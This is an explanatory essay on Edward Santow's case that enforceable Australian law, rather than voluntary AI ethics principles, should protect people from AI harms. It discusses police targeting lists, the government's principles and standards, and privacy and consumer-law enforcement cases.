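# Edward Santow's argument for law over voluntary AI ethics principles

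## Santow, the 2019 AI Ethics Principles and the Australian legal setting

Edward Santow is an Australian human rights lawyer who argues that voluntary ethics principles cannot protect people from harm by artificial intelligence (AI). He says that existing law applies to AI, that regulators should enforce it, and that parliament should fill its gaps. In November 2019, the Australian Government published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles for organisations that build or use AI. Santow was then the country's Human Rights Commissioner.

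He held that post from 2016 until July 2021, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2021), where he became a professor soon afterwards. The post sits within the Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body that investigates and advises on human rights questions but cannot make a government take its advice. Earlier, he lectured in law at the University of New South Wales, according to *Edward Santow*, a profile by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). He then ran the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a Sydney non-profit that brings test cases and offers free legal help. His interest in AI dates from that job.

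### The police list

Santow had no background in technology. In a speech at the University, Santow (2022) recalled a boy who came to the centre because police officers kept approaching him at school, in the street, and at home between midnight and 6am. More children followed, some as young as 12, and all had dark skin. (Mukherjee, summarising a later podcast interview, wrote "almost all".) The centre eventually learned that they were all on a police list, which Santow calls the Suspect Target Management Plan. He said that the New South Wales police had built the list with an algorithm trained on the state's criminal justice database, and that the algorithm reproduced the prejudice in the data. In *Still on a learning curve*, an interview in the Queensland Law Society's magazine, QLS Proctor, he added that the centre knew nothing of any algorithm until a minister admitted to it under questioning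 in parliament.

The official record supports the main part of this story but complicates the part about AI. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, the state's police watchdog, began investigating the scheme, properly called the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, in 2018. It reported in *An investigation into the formulation and use of the NSW Police Force* (2020) and *An investigation into the use of the NSW Police Force Suspect Targeting* (2023). Police introduced the plan in 2000 and revised it in 2005 and 2020, so Santow's clients of about 2012 would have come under the 2005 version.

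Under that version, officers in each local command picked the targets themselves, using charge histories, local crime information and their own knowledge of active offenders. They ran a risk assessment tool only after picking a target. They ranked up to 13 types of crime by the risk each posed to the area, scored the person against each type, and added six measures of the person's "disposition", such as time spent in prison. From these entries, the tool produced a score and a rating such as "medium" or "extreme". Officers then drew up a plan of action, which could include patrols past the target's home and orders to stop and search.

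In the third version, from November 2020, selection did start with a database. Software called Chimera used a Crime Severity Index to shortlist people whose offences totalled more than 400 points. Each offence scored 185 minus its place in a national ranking of seriousness, so murder, ranked first, scored 184. But police told the watchdog, the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, that officers did not have to use the index, and often they plainly did not. Of the 128 young targets whose scores the commission could find, 38 scored below 400, including five who scored zero.

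This looks like officers' judgement combined with a points system rather than a model trained on data. The watchdog worried about bias in the second version because it thought selection was too loose, not because a machine controlled it. Santow's description is easier to defend under the broad definition of AI that his Commission later used, which includes "some forms of automation" and algorithmic decision making. Still, the story is a better example of discriminatory targeting that involved a data tool than of an early AI failure.

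The figures on the discrimination itself are stark but disputed. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission examined all 429 people under 18 whom police had put on the plan between August 2016 and August 2018. Police records flagged 72 per cent of them as possibly Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The police objected that this flag exaggerates the share, and gave lower figures of 42 per cent in one place and 47 per cent in another. In the later group of 133 young people, the share was 48 per cent. Santow puts the Indigenous share of the state's population at less than 3 per cent, so even the lowest estimate is many times the population share.

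His clients may also have been atypical in the charges they had faced. He remembers that most had not even been accused of serious offences, whereas police had charged the 429 an average of 26 times each before listing them. Four had no charges. One was a nine-year-old Aboriginal child whom police had recorded at least 32 times as a victim of domestic violence or a child at risk.

Both a non-binding remedy and a legal one played a part in the scheme's end. In 2020 the police accepted all 15 of the watchdog's recommendations and rewrote the policy. The watchdog then checked how officers were applying the new policy and found that little had changed. In a draft report sent to the police in May 2023, it took the view that the plan's use on children amounted to maladministration, a statutory term that covers conduct "unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory in its effect".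 Police stopped using the plan on under-18s that October and said they would drop it for adults in December. The watchdog therefore made no formal finding. Towards Truth's *Pre-emptive policing*, a history of the program, gives its dates as 2000 to 2023.

So a promise to do better achieved little, while a body with legal powers of investigation got a result after five years. But having a law was not enough either, because the law on police searches had been in force throughout and the watchdog still found records suggesting that officers had acted outside it.

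### From the Commission to the Institute

Santow's public case on AI dates from 2018, when the Commission began a project on human rights and technology. Six months before the AI Ethics Principles appeared, he argued in an interview, *The challenge of technology and human rights* (Cornish, 2019), that the first step was to apply existing rules to the new setting: "I don't think we need to develop new benchmarks". The Commission published a discussion paper in December 2019, and Santow wrote an editorial for the journal *Science* in April 2020. The project ended with the *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021). Santow is one of its six authors and signed the foreword, but the views in the body of the report are formally the Commission's. He and Nicholas Davis co-founded the Human Technology Institute at the University, and the minister for industry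 and science launched it in October 2022.

Mukherjee reports that in that time Santow also helped develop Australia's voluntary AI safety standard. He defended it as the practical guidance that businesses had asked for, summarising their message as "no more fluffy principles". He also sees benefits in the technology. Half of the Commission's project was about making digital products accessible to people with disability, and he often praises an app that describes the world aloud to blind users.

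### The AI Ethics Principles

The principles began as a draft by Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency. Its discussion paper of April 2019 proposed eight "core principles", among them "do no harm" and a separate principle of compliance with the law. The government took public comments and released its own list that November. Legal compliance was no longer a principle in its own right; the government explained instead that the list was meant to complement existing regulation. The eight, in brief, are:

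- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not lead to unfair discrimination.
- Privacy protection and security: they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: they should work reliably and for their intended purpose.
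- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an AI system is significantly affecting them.
- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its output.
- Accountability: identifiable people should answer for a system's outcomes, and humans should oversee it.

An organisation may adopt all of these, some of them or none. Sadler, in *Alan Finkel on AI ethics and law*, reported soon after the release that the framework was voluntary and "aspirational", and that National Australia Bank, the Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and a small software firm, Flamingo AI, would try it out. Critics were already calling the framework "fluffy" and a public relations exercise, and some wanted the government to work on applying existing law instead. Others, then, shared Santow's main point. Alan Finkel, the government's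 chief scientist, supported ethical leadership on AI but told Federal Court judges that uncertainty about how existing law applied to it was itself a danger.

The dispute is mostly about legal force. Human rights, fairness and privacy are all on the government's list, and Farthing and colleagues count the AI Ethics Principles among the initiatives that support a human rights approach to technology, by which they mean building human rights into law, policy and decision making. Their approach has five parts: participation, accountability, non-discrimination and equality, empowerment, and legality. Much of this overlaps with the government's eight principles. The main differences are in accountability, which for the Commission includes "mechanisms to enforce rights", and legality, which means that the law recognises those rights as enforceable. There is also some disagreement over content, since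 "fairness" is a looser word than "discrimination" in a statute.

### Law, co-regulation, self-regulation and ethics

The ways of governing a technology differ in who writes the rules and in what happens to somebody who breaks them.

Parliament writes a law, and a court can enforce it. Under the Racial Discrimination Act 1975, it is unlawful for a landlord to turn away a tenant because of race. The tenant can complain to the Commission, which tries to settle the matter, and can then seek compensation in a federal court. The Act is technology-neutral, meaning it applies to the landlord's conduct whatever tool is used, so it can cover a tenant-screening program without mentioning AI.

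Co-regulation divides the work of regulating between industry and government, backed by legislation. Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, for example, industry associations draft codes on harmful online material, and the eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator, registers the codes that meet the Act's standards. A company that ignores a direction to comply with a registered code risks a civil penalty.

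Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Australian advertisers, for example, have their own code of ethics, and Ad Standards, a body funded by the industry, rules on complaints from the public. It can ask an advertiser to withdraw an advertisement and can publish its decision, but it cannot fine anyone.

An ethical framework such as the AI Ethics Principles need not have even a complaints body. If a bank signs up to the principles and then deploys an unfair lending model, it has broken a promise, but a rejected customer has no claim unless the bank has also broken a law. A breach does have consequences, however, if a company has written the principle into a contract or a government has made it a condition of buying software.

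In the foreword to the final report, Santow wrote that "the law cannot be the only answer". The Commission's first recommendation likewise includes co-regulation and self-regulation alongside law as parts of effective regulation. The Commission holds that ethical frameworks which uphold human rights can complement enforceable protections "but they cannot replace them".

### Rights without a national human rights act

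The appeal to existing law depends on what that law contains, and here Australia is unusual among liberal democracies. It has signed the seven core United Nations human rights treaties that Farthing and colleagues list:

- the two general covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights;
- the conventions on racial discrimination, discrimination against women, the rights of the child, and the rights of persons with disabilities;
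- the convention against torture.

But a treaty does not give anyone in Australia a right to sue until parliament puts its terms into a statute, and parliament has done so only piecemeal. Australia has no national human rights act. A federal parliamentary committee recommended one in May 2024, but parliament has not passed one.

Australia instead has a set of separate laws. Four federal statutes deal with discrimination on the grounds of race, sex, disability and age. The Privacy Act 1988 governs personal information, consumer law covers misleading conduct and unsafe products, and administrative law lets people challenge government decisions. None of them was written as a general code of rights, and each has its own tests, exemptions and regulator. Human rights protections are weaker still where companies are concerned. The Commission relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human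 Rights, which set out a responsibility for businesses to respect human rights but are not a treaty, so a person harmed by a company's AI system again needs a domestic statute.

People's legal protection also depends on where they live. The Australian Capital Territory, Victoria and Queensland have human rights statutes, and police in Victoria, for example, must act compatibly with the rights in the state's charter. New South Wales had no such statute while the Suspect Targeting Management Plan was running. A boy whom officers woke at midnight could not simply argue that the visits breached his right to privacy or equal treatment. His lawyers had to prove a specific wrong that the law already recognised, such as trespass, an unlawful search or racial discrimination.

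## Why Santow says ethics principles cannot replace law

Santow's case against relying on ethics rests on four premises:

1. Many of the harms that people call ethical risks of AI, such as racial discrimination, are already unlawful.
2. Calling them ethical implies that an organisation can choose whether to avoid them, when it has no such choice.
3. Ethical frameworks are vague, overlap with one another, and carry no penalty for the organisation and no remedy for the person harmed.
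4. Human rights law supplies what the frameworks lack, namely agreed content and binding duties.

Santow concludes that law should come first, regulators second and ethics third. He himself made the claims about unlawfulness and choice in interviews. The detailed argument about frameworks and human rights law comes mostly from the 2021 report he wrote with Commission colleagues.

In December 2019, when the Commission released its discussion paper, Santow told Sadler in *Edward Santow on AI and human rights* that ethical frameworks belong in a third tier below laws and regulatory bodies, but that with new technologies "the conventional pyramid has been turned on its head". People start with an ethical framework, he said, and may never ask whether the law applies. One possible explanation, from OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?*, is that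 general guidelines appeal because they constrain innovation less while Europe, the United States and China compete over AI. Four months later, Santow again put law first in an editorial in *Science*, calling for more rigorous use of existing law and then targeted reform to fill the gaps, according to Justicia's *Emerging from AI utopia* (2020).

Santow does leave room for ethics, telling Sadler that frameworks "can be incredibly useful" where the law is "appropriately silent". The word "appropriately" matters because parliament may be silent on a question that is best left to judgement, or may not have dealt with it yet. The Commission would use ethics where the law does not, "and should not", lay down a clear rule, which restates the distinction without explaining how to draw it.

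### Legal duties with an ethical label

In the Australia Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a webinar held as the final report came out, Santow imagined a bank with a sign in its window turning away women, Jews or people of a particular ethnic background. Everyone would call the sign unlawful, he said, but if an algorithm had the same effect, people would start to wonder whether the issue was legal or ethical. This made him want to "bang my shoe on the table". He said that such discrimination was a legal issue and "completely unlawful right now". In 2019 he had told Sadler that "racial discrimination is not a choice at all, everyone must comply".

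The sign is an easy case because a bank that refuses women for being women discriminates directly, whether or not it uses software. But a model that leaves out sex and race can still produce a disparity, because other data, such as postcode or work history, may stand in for them. A court would then have to decide whether this was indirect discrimination, meaning an unreasonable rule or practice that looks neutral but disadvantages people with a protected attribute. The bank might persuade the court that its model was a reasonable way to predict who will repay. So "completely unlawful" is too strong for a model of this kind, even if it has the same effect as direct discrimination.

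Some unfairness falls outside discrimination law. A model that scores people lower for shopping at cheap stores may be unfair to them without disadvantaging any race, sex or age group. This doesn't contradict the premise, which is about many harms, not all of them.

The claim about choice faces a different objection, which is that few moral philosophers think ethical duties are optional. There is also a long tradition of identifying justice with the moral rights that the law ought to enforce. The Commission itself notes that the medical and legal professions can turn ethical codes into binding rules. Santow is right if he means only that signing up to a voluntary framework is optional. The bank example illustrates how the word "ethical" might lead managers to treat a legal duty as a matter of choice, but it is not evidence that managers behave this way.

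### Do frameworks change what people do?

In a 2019 discussion paper quoted by Sadler, the Australian Human Rights Commission complained of a "proliferation of overlapping ethical frameworks" that could hinder industry's own efforts to comply. A multinational company may be subject to a great many of them. In 2021, the Commission added that the frameworks are too abstract to build from. Many include "do no harm", for example, but there is no agreement on what this requires of an engineer designing a decision-making tool.

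The Commission cited two studies. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reviewed 47 frameworks in 2020 and found "a wide and thorny gap" between the frameworks' concepts and what anyone had achieved. In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked participants to respond to 11 short scenarios and told some participants to consider the code. The instruction "had no observed effect". This is decent evidence that pointing people to a code does little to change their decisions in hypothetical scenarios. It is weaker evidence about a company that has built its principles into budgets and product reviews.

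In the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey summarised by the law firm Maddocks, 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29 per cent had implemented responsible AI practices, and 12 per cent reached the survey's "Leading" category. This gap fits Santow's view of principles, but the survey does not show whether even fewer respondents would have implemented these practices without principles. A similar survey on privacy law might also find a gap between agreement and practice.

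Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights campaign group, argues in *Digital fairness, AI self-regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework* that voluntary safeguards weaken or drift when ignoring them is very profitable. It bases this on industries such as tobacco, gambling and finance. If this is right, drafting ethics principles more clearly will not be enough.

Penalties are therefore important to Santow's argument. In answers written with a co-author, Santow (2024) described a rule that nobody enforces as "just a good idea". That description also fits a statute that no regulator enforces, so the case for ranking law above ethics depends on what regulators and courts do as well as on what parliament has passed.

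Microsoft, Telstra and the Digital Industry Group, which represents technology companies, were among those who told the Commission that soft rules, such as self-regulation and co-regulation, adapt more easily to a fast-moving technology. The Commission agreed that such rules are quick to write and revise, and that they draw on knowledge of the sector. But it held that regulation should generally target the outcome of using a technology and only rarely the technology itself. This gives Santow a reply to the argument about speed, since a ban on refusing customers because of their race still applies when a bank changes its software. The reply works less well for technical questions, such as how to test a model before release, where the industry has a point. Most of those who made submissions wanted soft rules to supplement law rather than replace it.

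### What human rights add to a list of values

The five parts of the Commission's human rights approach, known by the acronym PANEL, each add something to a list like the government's. Suppose that an employer is thinking of buying software to rank job applicants:

- **Participation:** the employer involves the people whom the software will affect, such as applicants with disability, in the decision. A company can adopt a list of values without asking anybody.
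- **Accountability:** somebody monitors whether the employer respects human rights standards, and there is a mechanism to enforce them. The government's principle of the same name gives nobody the job of enforcing it.
- **Non-discrimination and equality:** the employer applies the tests of discrimination law and pays special attention to vulnerable people. With "fairness" alone, it could pick whichever test its software passes.
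- **Empowerment:** applicants understand how the software affects them, and they know about a review process or remedy and can use it. A complaints form that nobody can find might satisfy a principle of contestability on paper.
- **Legality:** the law recognises the applicants' rights as enforceable.

Without legality, an employer could ignore the other four PANEL principles and harm only its reputation. But legality is Australia's weakest area because the country has no national human rights act. PANEL is therefore partly a description of existing law and partly a call for more law.

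The Commission has good support for saying that human rights have agreed content. Governments have signed the human rights treaties, and a large body of case law explains what the rights mean in particular disputes. People who draft an AI framework have no such shared foundation. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, in *AI governance by human rights centered design*, likewise call international human rights standards "the most promising basis" for a coherent set of rules. They add that these standards can meet many of the concerns described as AI ethics, "albeit not all".

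The philosopher Cansu Canca, founder of the AI Ethics Lab, doubts that human rights can settle the hard questions. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, was replying to people who wanted to replace ethics with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not to Santow. Her example is AI that diagnoses disease. Better diagnosis serves the right to life, but developers need patients' data to build the tools, which harms the right to privacy. If engineers can fully protect privacy, there is no conflict, and any sensible ethical theory would recommend the same thing. But if they cannot, and patients are dying in the meantime, the Declaration offers no answer because it does not rank the two rights. National laws may settle the matter, but each country will then interpret the rights in its own way.

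Canca argues that ethical theory at least offers ways to continue the analysis. A utilitarian would look for the policy that does the least harm overall. A Kantian would ask what privacy requires when names have been removed from the data and only a sophisticated effort could trace it to anyone. A theorist of justice would look at how gains and losses are distributed among different groups.

This is a good objection to the Declaration, which has only thirty articles, but a weaker one to human rights law as courts apply it. Courts often deal with such conflicts by asking whether a limit on a right is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Santow reasoned this way in the 2021 webinar when he said that "targeted, proportionate uses" of facial recognition might be justified case by case. He could also point out that a company free to choose between Canca's theories can choose the one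 that permits its product.

Canca is still right that ethics is needed inside the law as well as where no law applies, which the pyramid leaves out. A judge who decides whether better diagnosis is worth a loss of privacy is making a moral judgement, even if the legal test is whether the loss is "proportionate". Santow's ranking makes most sense as a claim about who should decide, with courts and regulators ahead of the company that built the system.

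The other half of the fourth premise, that human rights law supplies binding duties, is the weakest part of the argument. Treaties bind the states that join them, not the companies that build and sell much of the AI in question. The Commission wrote that companies are "obliged to respect human rights" under the UN Guiding Principles, but these are closer in legal force to an ethical framework than to the Racial Discrimination Act, so relying on them weakens an argument against soft rules.

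Santow could reply, as the Commission does, that international law requires Australia to take active steps to protect human rights, and that parliament can do this by passing laws that bind companies. A second reply is implicit in his bank example, which relies on Australian statutes that already apply to banks. Both replies are sound, but in both the company's duty comes from domestic legislation. Where parliament has not legislated, human rights law sets a well-developed standard for companies but does not legally require them to meet it.

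### The Commission's conditions for a useful framework

The Commission did not want to abolish ethical frameworks. When it asked the public about them in 2019, some respondents, including PwC, Microsoft and the Australian Red Cross, saw some benefit, especially in frameworks that were grounded in human rights law or quicker to adapt than legislation. Many more were strongly sceptical, particularly of frameworks adopted by private companies. They worried most often that companies would offer ethics as an alternative to binding law.

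Its final report set three conditions for an effective framework:

- It must not be a substitute for the law. A company or agency cannot use it to justify leaving people with no way to challenge a decision.
- It must be consistent with international human rights law.
- It must give practical guidance to the people who develop and use AI.

The Commission also dropped its proposal, made in the discussion paper of 16 December 2019, for an independent inquiry to assess how well ethical frameworks worked and consolidate them. The Law Council of Australia and the Commonwealth Bank were among the supporters, some of whom hoped for clearer expectations. Several academics used Santow's own argument against the proposal, objecting that an inquiry would distract from the more pressing task of applying binding law. Others said that enough research existed already. The Commission accepted that recent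 research had reduced the need for an inquiry. It instead recommended that a new AI Safety Commissioner, an independent expert body, oversee the frameworks and have the power to review particular ones from time to time.

### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

Although Santow argues that principles cannot replace law, he reportedly helped to write another voluntary document, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which the government released on 5 September 2024. Its acknowledgements list Santow's institute as one of three partners that contributed extensively, alongside Data61 and the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that works on responsible AI. They do not name Santow, so the evidence for his personal part is Mukherjee's summary of the podcast. According to the Human Technology Institute (2024), he also sat on the government's temporary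 AI Expert Group, but that group advised on high-risk AI, which was separate from work on the standard.

The standard is much more concrete than the 2019 principles. It has ten "guardrails", aimed mainly at organisations that deploy AI, and comes with advice on what to put in contracts with suppliers. Under the 2019 principle of reliability, for instance, a system should work as intended. An organisation following the standard writes acceptance criteria, tests the system against them before release, and keeps monitoring it. It also appoints an overall owner for AI and keeps records that let outsiders check its compliance.

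One worked example describes a fictional company, ManufaxCo, that uses cameras and AI to spot accident risks in a warehouse. The system works well until the company brings in machinery that was not in its training data. It then misses hazards, staff report several near misses, and the developers retrain it. An engineer could learn more from this example than from a principle such as "do no harm".

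The standard meets the Commission's three conditions fairly well. The department wrote that it did not seek to create new legal obligations, and it included a table of the existing laws that might apply to each kind of harm, from negligence to discrimination. It said the main purpose was to protect people's safety and rights. The institute says it focused on this human-centred approach.

Santow did not present the standard as a replacement for law, either. In the University of Technology Sydney's *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024), a statement released the same day, his co-director Nicholas Davis promoted the standard, while Santow called for legislation by 2025 at the latest and said that regulators should do more to enforce existing laws. Supporting the standard is therefore consistent with his priorities, as long as law comes first.

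The department closely aligned nine of the voluntary standard's ten guardrails with the mandatory ones it was then proposing, and told organisations that the standard set expectations for future legislation. The government dropped the mandatory version in December 2025, which left businesses with only the voluntary half of the plan. This is the upside-down pyramid that Santow had described six years earlier. He can hardly be blamed for it, as he had asked for both halves. But "no more fluffy principles" was a complaint about vagueness, and the standard fixed only that. A person harmed by a company that ignores the standard has no more of a remedy than under the 2019 principles.

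By then the government had published the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (21 October 2025), which condenses the standard's ten guardrails into six practices and covers developers as well as deployers. The practices are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The law firm Allens says the guidance replaces the standard, while the Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it "evolves" the standard.

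The change took 13 months, which supports the industry's point about speed. The National AI Centre kept the table of existing laws and aligned the six practices with the 2019 AI Ethics Principles. The government therefore still uses these principles, which Santow thought belonged in the third tier, as a reference point for its main advice to business.

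## How existing law applies to AI, and how well it is enforced

Putting law ahead of ethics protects people only if the law covers AI and somebody enforces it. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Congress that regulation of AI was essential. That August, Santow, Nicholas Davis and Sophie Farthing argued in *Do we need a new law for AI?*, an article that the University of Technology Sydney republished from The Conversation, that technology companies calling for AI laws assume none apply yet, and that this assumption is "plain wrong". In their view, much of the problem is inconsistent enforcement against those who develop and use AI, rather than the content of the law.

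They are a little unfair to the companies, since a company can ask for new law while knowing that existing law applies. But the legal claim doesn't depend on the companies' motives, and Santow had reached it by 2019. He told Sadler that the Commission had expected to find a strong case for "a huge amount of new legislation", but found instead that the laws were strong and "the primary problem" was weak enforcement.

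### The abacus example

The 2023 article uses the example of a health insurance adviser to explain technology neutrality. If she takes secret commissions or gives negligent advice, she breaks the law, whether she uses an abacus or the most sophisticated AI.

The rule stays the same, but applying it may get harder. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the adviser took reasonable care. That might mean checking her sums if she used an abacus, or, if she used an AI system, knowing what the developer tested it on and when to distrust its answers. Courts may have few earlier cases to guide them on how much checking of an AI system is enough. A technology-neutral law covers a new tool immediately, but people may not know how to comply until regulators issue guidance or courts decide some cases.

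Clearwater, in *No new acronyms required*, traces the argument for relying on existing law to the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who warned against inventing a separate body of law for each new technology, or a "law of the horse". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied that targeted adjustments sometimes make sense. Santow is closer to Lessig because he also wants targeted reform.

### A recruitment tool trained on past hires

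Suppose an engineering firm trains a program on ten years of its own hiring decisions, which mostly favoured men, and uses it to rank applicants. The firm removed applicants' sex from the data, but the program has learnt to mark applicants down for career breaks and part-time work, which are more common among women. Of 200 men and 200 women who apply, it shortlists 60 men and 30 women. One of the women who wasn't shortlisted wants to challenge the result.

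She could allege direct discrimination, but she would have to prove that the firm treated her less favourably because of her sex or a characteristic that women generally share. Indirect discrimination fits better, since she need not show that anybody meant to exclude women. The Sex Discrimination Act 1984 covers the arrangements that an employer makes for choosing staff, so it covers shortlisting. She would have to prove two main things:

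1. The firm imposed a condition, requirement or practice. Here, it interviewed only people above a certain score.
2. The practice disadvantaged women, or was likely to. Shortlisting rates of 30 per cent for men and 15 per cent for women would be good evidence.

The firm must then prove that the practice was reasonable. A court would consider how serious the disadvantage was, whether the firm could have reduced it, and whether it was proportionate to the firm's aim. To show that high scorers make good engineers, the firm would need separate evidence about job performance, because a program trained on past hires has learnt only whom the firm used to choose.

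Her first and bigger difficulty is finding out that a program ranked the applicants and how it scored men and women. A rejection email is unlikely to mention either. She could use the Privacy Act to ask for the information the firm holds about her, but the firm can sometimes withhold evaluations that form part of a commercially sensitive decision. Even if she obtained her own score, it would not show how the program scored the other 399 applicants.

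If she did find out, she could complain to the Commission for free, preferably within two years. The Commission could not rule on the case, so if she and the firm did not settle, she would have 60 days to apply to a federal court. There she could ask for an order making the firm hand over documents. The court could award her compensation, or order the firm to employ her or not to repeat the conduct. Since October 2024, an applicant who loses generally does not have to pay the other side's legal costs.

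The 2019 fairness principle would give her none of this. It might lead the firm to check for bias before it rejects anyone, but it doesn't help her if the firm ignores it.

### The simulated electricity retailer

Santow co-wrote, with six others, the Commission's technical paper on how this kind of bias arises. *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical electricity retailer that predicts which applicants will be profitable and offers competitive prices only to them. The Gradient Institute generated artificial customer records, usually 10,000 for each scenario, so it could introduce one problem at a time without using real people's personal data.

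It then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each fact about a customer, such as income, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of being profitable. The retailer accepts everyone above a threshold. The team compared groups on three measures:

- Selection parity: does each group have the same chance of selection?
- Equal opportunity: among people who would be profitable, does each group have the same chance of selection?
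- Precision parity: among people whom the retailer selects, is the same share of each group profitable?

The table shows the disadvantaged group's results relative to everyone else's. For example, −25% means that the retailer selected members of that group 25 per cent less often.

| Source of the problem, and any remedy | Group | Selection | Equal opportunity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap in incomes | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | −25% | −4% | −8% |
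| After lowering the group's threshold | | −2% | +5% | −23% |
| Outdated records | Women | −16% | −13% | +5% |
| After deleting sex from the data | | −10% | −8% | +3% |
| After retraining on current data | | −1% | 0% | +1% |
| Prejudiced customer service staff | South-east Asian Australians | −10% | −1% | −1% |
| After removing the staff's bias | | −1% | 0% | +1% |
| Too few young people in the data | Under-25s | +23% | −9% | +2% |
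| Model without age or anything that indicates it | Under-25s | −18% | −9% | +18% |
| After restoring age | | +5% | +6% | +7% |

Removing applicants' sex from the data only partly worked because the model used browsing history as a substitute. It gave browsing typical of women a weight of −2.88, compared with 0.32 after retraining on current data. Hiding age made things worse, and restoring it raised the model's accuracy from 88 to 90 per cent. The retailer also could not satisfy every measure at once. When it selected Indigenous applicants at nearly the same rate as others, more of those it accepted were unprofitable, and it would probably have had to write off their debts.

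The scenario about prejudiced staff is the most troubling for enforcement. Staff refuse south-east Asian customers extra time to pay, so these customers build up late fees and look unprofitable in the records. Anyone who tests the model against those records will find it almost equally accurate for both groups, because the records themselves reflect the staff's prejudice.

Lattimore and colleagues found a risk of unlawful race, sex or age discrimination in every scenario, but said that only a detailed legal analysis could settle whether the retailer had broken the law. They also accepted that some unfairness may be "difficult or even impossible to prove in a court". Their conclusions were more cautious than Santow's the following year about the bank's algorithm. The results depend on assumptions that the team built into the data, so they are good evidence of how bias can arise but not of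 how common it is among real retailers.

### Consumer law: Trivago

The hotel comparison site Trivago told Australians that it would quickly find them the best deal or cheapest rate for a hotel. But its algorithm gave a lot of weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. In 66.8 per cent of listings, the offer it highlighted was more expensive than another offer on the site, according to *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law.

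The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Trivago in August 2018. The Federal Court found in January 2020 that the company had misled consumers, and an appeal failed that November. In April 2022, the court ordered Trivago to pay $44.7 million.

This case best supports Santow's claim. The Australian Consumer Law's ban on misleading conduct covers ranking algorithms without mentioning them. Customers did not have to discover for themselves that the algorithm had steered them to more expensive rooms, because a regulator with the power to sue did it for them.

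The result was still imperfect. Trivago admitted receiving about $58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. That is more than the penalty, although the judge said the penalty was many times Trivago's profit from the conduct. The New Daily (2022) reported that he put consumers' losses at about $30 million and noted that "no remediation has occurred". The case also did not address whether Trivago's algorithm was fair. According to the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*, the trial judge found that Trivago had not sufficiently disclosed how the ranking worked, so the same algorithm might have been lawful with a clear enough disclosure.

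### Privacy law: Clearview AI, Bunnings and Kmart

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, can also start an investigation itself. It has found that three users of facial recognition broke the Privacy Act, with mixed results.

Clearview AI, an American company, collected images of people's faces from the web and sold a tool for searching them. In October 2021, the Australian Information Commissioner found that it had breached Australians' privacy and ordered it to destroy the data it had collected from people in Australia. Clearview asked a tribunal to review the decision. According to the OAIC, the tribunal found in May 2023 that the Privacy Act bound Clearview and that the company had breached two privacy principles. However, Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act* notes that the tribunal did not consider the scraping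 unfair. Clearview withdrew its case that August, so the original order stands.

The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that the question of whether Clearview had obeyed the order was "not easily answered" because the company was not in Australia and checking was technically difficult. InnovationAus' *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach* reports that she decided against further action in August 2024. Although the law applied to Clearview, people it was meant to protect may still have their faces in the company's database.

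Bunnings, a hardware chain, scanned the faces of people entering more than 60 of its stores between 2018 and 2021 and compared them with a list of known offenders. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled in 2024 that this was unlawful, partly because customers had not consented and signs were unclear or missing, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*.

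On 4 February 2026 (Gadens, *Facial recognition technology on trial*), the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the most important part of Kind's ruling. It held that Bunnings could scan faces without consent for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers. The OAIC said the Tribunal agreed with Kind that Bunnings had failed to notify people properly and should have formally assessed the risks. The Tribunal also agreed that the Act covers even a momentary collection of personal data.

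Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*, she told other retailers to treat the decision as a case study "rather than a green light". On 1 December 2026, Bunnings announced it would bring the technology to most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026).

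Kmart, a department store chain with the same owner, used facial recognition to combat refund fraud in 28 stores from June 2020 to July 2022. In September 2025, Kind found that Kmart had captured the faces of everyone who entered, and that this was indiscriminate and disproportionate, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s OAIC rules on Kmart’s use of facial recognition*. Kmart also sought a review and was still waiting for a decision when the tribunal ruled on Bunnings, according to Ragtrader's *Bunnings scores in FRT appeal, Kmart awaits verdict*.

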